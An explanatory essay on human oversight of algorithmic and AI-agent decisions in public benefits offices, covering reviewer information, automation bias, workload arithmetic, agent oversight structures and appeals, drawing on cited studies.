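A person should approve any decision to stop a tenant's rent assistance, even when every rule gives the same clear answer, because the tenant could lose her home before anyone corrected a mistake. An agent can send a reminder letter without approval because an unnecessary letter does much less harm.

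*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, proposes a rule that software may put people in a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". A benefits office could likewise let an agent approve claims and require an official to decide every refusal, though taxpayers would then bear the cost of any wrongful approvals. The rule also needs a time limit for reviews, since a three-month wait can harm a claimant as much as a refusal.

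### What the reviewer should receive

Suppose the system proposes to suspend payments to a tenant who has not answered two letters about a lodger. The reviewer needs the letters, the evidence that a lodger exists, the notes of the tenant's calls, and the rule the system applied, with its result. She also needs to know what is at stake on each side. The suspension might prevent an overpayment of £60 a week, but the tenant is already a month behind with her rent. If the reviewer receives only a risk score and the word "suspend", she has no basis for disagreeing.

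The reviewer must also have the power to depart from the verdict. Where the law leaves no room for an exception, she should be able to hold the suspension and refer the case to someone who can change the rule or seek legal advice. Manual review did little good in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal because officials rarely departed from the software's choices.

Reviewers should not need more effort to disagree with the system than to agree with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. If an office lets reviewers confirm a suspension with one click but requires a form to cancel it, it should therefore expect them to confirm too many. It could ask for a one-sentence reason for either decision.

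### How discretion moves to system designers

Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, argued in 1980 that front-line officials such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy as well as carry it out. They have too many cases and too little time, and no instructions cover every situation they meet, so the public experiences a policy largely through their choices. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) restates what Lipsky called the "essential paradox" of their work, that they must follow a script and also respond to the individual.

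In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers shift discretion from caseworkers to software designers. In a "street-level" bureaucracy, a caseworker decides each claim. In a "screen-level" one, a caseworker still handles the claim, but a computer form steers the decision. In a "system-level" one, software decides the routine claims, and most of the remaining discretion belongs to the people who design the software and turn the law into code. A designer who raises a fraud threshold from 80 to 85 changes thousands of decisions without meeting any of the people affected, while a caseworker who thinks the threshold is too low can help only the claimant at hand.

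When an AI system replaces caseworkers, its designers do not take over everything the caseworkers contributed. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that an agency benefits from having officials with different moral outlooks. These officials correct one another, and some question instructions or blow the whistle. Replacing them with one system would remove that variety of outlooks, however much information the system could process.

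Using reviewers with different backgrounds makes a claimant's rent depend on who opens her file, which is a good reason to use consistent rules for ordinary claims. For escalated claims, an office can keep several such reviewers and have them compare decisions regularly. This limits the unfairness without leaving every hard case to one person's outlook.

### Cases that no machine flags

If officials see only flagged cases, they lose the chance to notice problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI in public services, observes that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

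*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates strategies for directing human reviewers to errors in cases from SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In one, a language model flags specific discrepancies in a case file, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. In another, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones without knowing where to look. The language model can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the file contains no trace of it.

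The simulation assumes that the model flags 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file, that 80 per cent of its flags are right, and that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors they check. Of 100 visible errors, the model would flag 80 and reviewers would correct 64. The model would also raise 20 false flags, so checking all 100 flags at five minutes each would take 500 minutes, or about eight minutes per corrected error. Chohlas-Wood found that using risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags. In the combined strategy, reviewers check all the flags first, then search risky cases that have none. But they never search a flagged case for other errors, so a family with a flagged payslip and an unrecorded rent increase would have only the payslip corrected.

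These are assumptions about a kind of tool that is largely unproven on SNAP errors. States still have an incentive to use it, because from October 2027 those with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or higher must pay part of the cost of benefits. The rate comes from a sample of households that receive SNAP, so wrongly refusing a family does not raise it. A state that chose cases for review only to lower this rate would have no reason to examine refusals.

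An office should therefore also let claimants ask for a review, and let caseworkers who are uneasy about a decision refer it to a reviewer even if it has not been flagged. Officials also need to read some cases that nobody has questioned, because a lack of objections is weak evidence that a decision was right. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6 per cent of defendants respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for a company that buys old debts. The audit found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10 per cent should have ended in a smaller award, and 32 per cent had errors that the company should have corrected first.

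### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require oversight to be "meaningful". He concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies require, because they often accept bad algorithmic advice and override good advice. He also argues that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency may adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person is nominally in charge, then blame that person when the system fails.

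*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one of the experiments behind this pessimism, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

Human reviewers can rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias, but they can also favour advice that confirms their own views. *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a realistic mock system for predicting crime, found that officers followed the system's recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers may well reject faulty advice, but a fair system would have trouble correcting their prejudices.

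In other Dutch experiments, people judged teachers after reading a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. But with both sources, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Researchers call this selective adherence. Civil servants in a later round, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not show this pattern, possibly because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

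The best evidence that human reviewers can catch a tool's errors comes from real decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) studied staff who screened calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, where a technical fault had caused the screening tool to show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard or read the allegations themselves, which probably helped them notice when a score made no sense.

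A new experiment by Worledge and colleagues gives a similar reason for optimism. In it, 66 law students reviewed debt cases against seven legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant gave a recommendation and highlighted the supporting passage in the original court filing. Students with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster on the average requirement. The assistant helped most when a requirement meant searching many pages, reducing errors by up to 62 per cent. The designers chose to highlight passages because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations can make people accept more wrong advice, while evidence they can verify helps them catch mistakes.

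The students had more time and resources than court staff, so the court might not get the same results. But both studies suggest that reviewers do better when they have independent information or can quickly check the machine's claim against a document. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly, and reducing their mental workload reduces automation bias. Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the American military academy, were less prone to automation bias than a similar sample of the public, although cadets may differ from other people in ways unrelated to training.

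Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and present evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have to review both. A benefits office could produce such evidence by mixing cases with known machine errors into a trial queue and counting how many of those errors its reviewers correct.

### How much time reviewers have

The check tested in the previous section raised 5,850 alarms a year, of which 900 were real. Reviewing all of them at 15 minutes each takes about 1,460 hours, or roughly a year's work for one full-time official. The office can cut those hours by spending less time on each alarm or leaving some unreviewed.

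| Reviewers' hours a year | Minutes per alarm if they review all | Alarms left over at 15 minutes each | Real breaches among those left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 730 | 7.5 | about 2,925 | about 450 |
| 365 | 3.75 | about 4,390 | about 675 |

The last row is close to actual practice in Los Angeles, where court attorneys have about four minutes per debt case to verify more than a dozen requirements. Research assistants who audited the same kind of case took 14.1 minutes on average, and a typical file had 55 pages. The court can receive 30,000 requests in a year, and reviewing them all would take 2,000 hours at four minutes each or about 7,050 hours at 14.1 minutes each.

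Short reviews also encourage careless decisions. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 85 per cent of the time, so a busy official could easily start ignoring alarms. Where the machine proposes decisions instead of raising alarms, the same time pressure leads officials to approve them without scrutiny. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that officials may "rubber stamp" a machine's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to judge it.

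Improving the check can save more time than hiring. If its false-alarm rate fell from 5 to 1 per cent and it still caught 900 breaches, it would raise 1,890 alarms, and half the original staff could spend 23 minutes on each. But if the office could lower the rate only by making the check less sensitive, it would save reviewers' time by missing more breaches and leaving more claimants unprotected.

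Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and then report back. His conditions include minimal privileges for the agents, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of networks and tools.

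These sensible security measures mainly limit what an agent can access. They could stop it from opening files in another district, but they would not reveal that it had wrongly refused a claim it had permission to refuse. An agency that followed Rojas's advice for benefit decisions would still need someone to judge the decisions.

Other officials at the same event described different approaches. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping people in the loop and said that whoever hands over such power remains responsible for the consequences. The National Institutes of Health is building a shared system for deploying AI and the policies that govern it. The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously, while the State Department teaches new foreign service officers how they may and may not use AI tools. Such measures may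 reduce the number of mistakes that reach reviewers, but they do not replace human review.

### Overseeing agents

An AI agent makes the staffing problem worse because it takes many actions per case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three common models of oversight, in which a person approves each decision, watches for exceptions, or sets objectives and reviews overall performance. All three were meant for systems that give a person a single output.

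An office can choose among four structures for overseeing an agent, or combine them.

| Structure | When it happens | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before the action | It can prevent harm | It is slow, and approval becomes a habit |
| Sampling | Soon after the decision | It covers cases that no check flagged | Rare errors may not be in the sample |
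| Batch audit | After months of decisions | It can show differences between groups | People have already lost money |
| Independent review | On a schedule or after a complaint | Outsiders can question the rule itself | It needs access, expertise and money |

If an agent takes 12 actions in each of 100,000 cases a year, having a person approve every action at ten seconds each takes more than 3,300 hours, and ten seconds is too short to assess a suspension. Reviewing only the 4,000 suspensions, at 15 minutes each, takes 1,000 hours, and a random sample of 1,000 other cases adds 250. The total is less than half as much time, and most of it goes to the decisions that can do the most damage.

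Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six agencies to learn whether existing oversight structures could handle AI agents. In these agencies, separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity can veto projects. Project teams consult them at fixed points, such as when a project starts or adds a new kind of data. Once a unit has approved a system, oversight largely stops. Relations between the teams and the units are often adversarial, and some teams reduce a project's scope before the units see it.

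One-off approval can work for software that changes twice a year, but an agent's conduct can vary from case to case. Schmitz and colleagues therefore propose moving daily oversight into the departments that use the agents, with central coordination and some central control. This makes sense because a benefits caseworker can recognise a bad suspension of benefits more easily than a cybersecurity specialist can. However, the interviewees said that front-line staff were already overloaded and saw new oversight duties as a burden. Unless the office gives caseworkers time for these duties, the bottleneck will only move to them. The study is small and covers one country, and its participants came from a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated.

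The researchers also recommend designing oversight screens with the officials who will use them. A caseworker can act on "rent payment suspended, nobody asked about hardship", but probably not on a list of database calls. The tools should also allow for steps done on paper or in old systems, which leave no log.

Organisations have so far been cautious with AI agents. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) describes OECD interviews with 25 organisations in 11 countries, including companies and public bodies. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many used checkpoints, where an agent works alone up to a fixed point and then waits for a person's approval. They mostly used agents for structured tasks where people could validate the results and errors were limited or reversible. Because the organisations were describing their own conduct, the interviews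 do not establish how carefully people review the work at checkpoints.

An office should record who is responsible for what, whatever structure it chooses. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between people and machines, and they argue that design decisions create these sinks. They would require clear human lines of accountability and staff who can verify that a system works. In the benefits office, the reviewer could answer for her judgment on the file she received, and the official who approved the threshold could answer for sending her 5,850 alarms with only four minutes to review each.

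### Reasons, appeals and changes to the rule

An internal check compares a decision with a rule, using facts the office already holds, but the person affected may know that those facts are wrong. If a letter tells her that her payment stopped because she began work at a bakery on 3 March, she can reply that the employee is her sister. Having to write such a specific reason may also help the reviewer notice that the evidence is weak.

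An appeal also lets the claimant challenge the rule itself. A court overturned Robodebt's averaging formula, which a check built on that formula could never have done. The judge does not work for the office and can order it to pay.

Appeals protect only some people, however. If claimants contested wrongful suspensions as rarely as Los Angeles defendants respond to debt claims, 1,000 wrongful suspensions would lead to 60 appeals. Even if all 60 succeeded, the other 940 people would get nothing unless the office reopened their cases. Green makes the related criticism that policies relying on review after a decision leave much of the work to the person harmed. An office can reduce that burden by continuing payment until the appeal ends and looking for similar cases whenever it loses an appeal.

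Successful appeals and reviewers' departures from a rule can also show where the rule needs to change. Suppose reviewers cancel 40 proposed suspensions in a quarter. In 6 cases the data were wrong, in 4 the program had miscounted the notice period, and in 30 the rule worked as written but the call notes mentioned an eviction. The first two problems need corrections to the records and the code. The other 30 cases are a reason to require an officer to ask about hardship before any suspension. That would change the policy, so the decision belongs to whoever has authority over the rule.

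The office should not let the software learn directly from reviewers' decisions. If reviewers believed one group's explanations more readily than another's, the software would learn the same bias. Escalated cases are also a biased sample, because they include many cases the software wrongly flagged and hardly any it wrongly passed. Before adopting a change, the office should test it on a random selection of past cases and see who would gain and who would lose.

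Some exceptions should not become rules. A reviewer may compare similar cases and decide to keep paying a tenant who missed two letters while nursing a dying parent. A written exemption for "caring for a dying relative" would raise new questions about which relatives count and what proof the office may demand from a family at such a time. The office could instead send any case that mentions a death or serious illness to a reviewer to decide.
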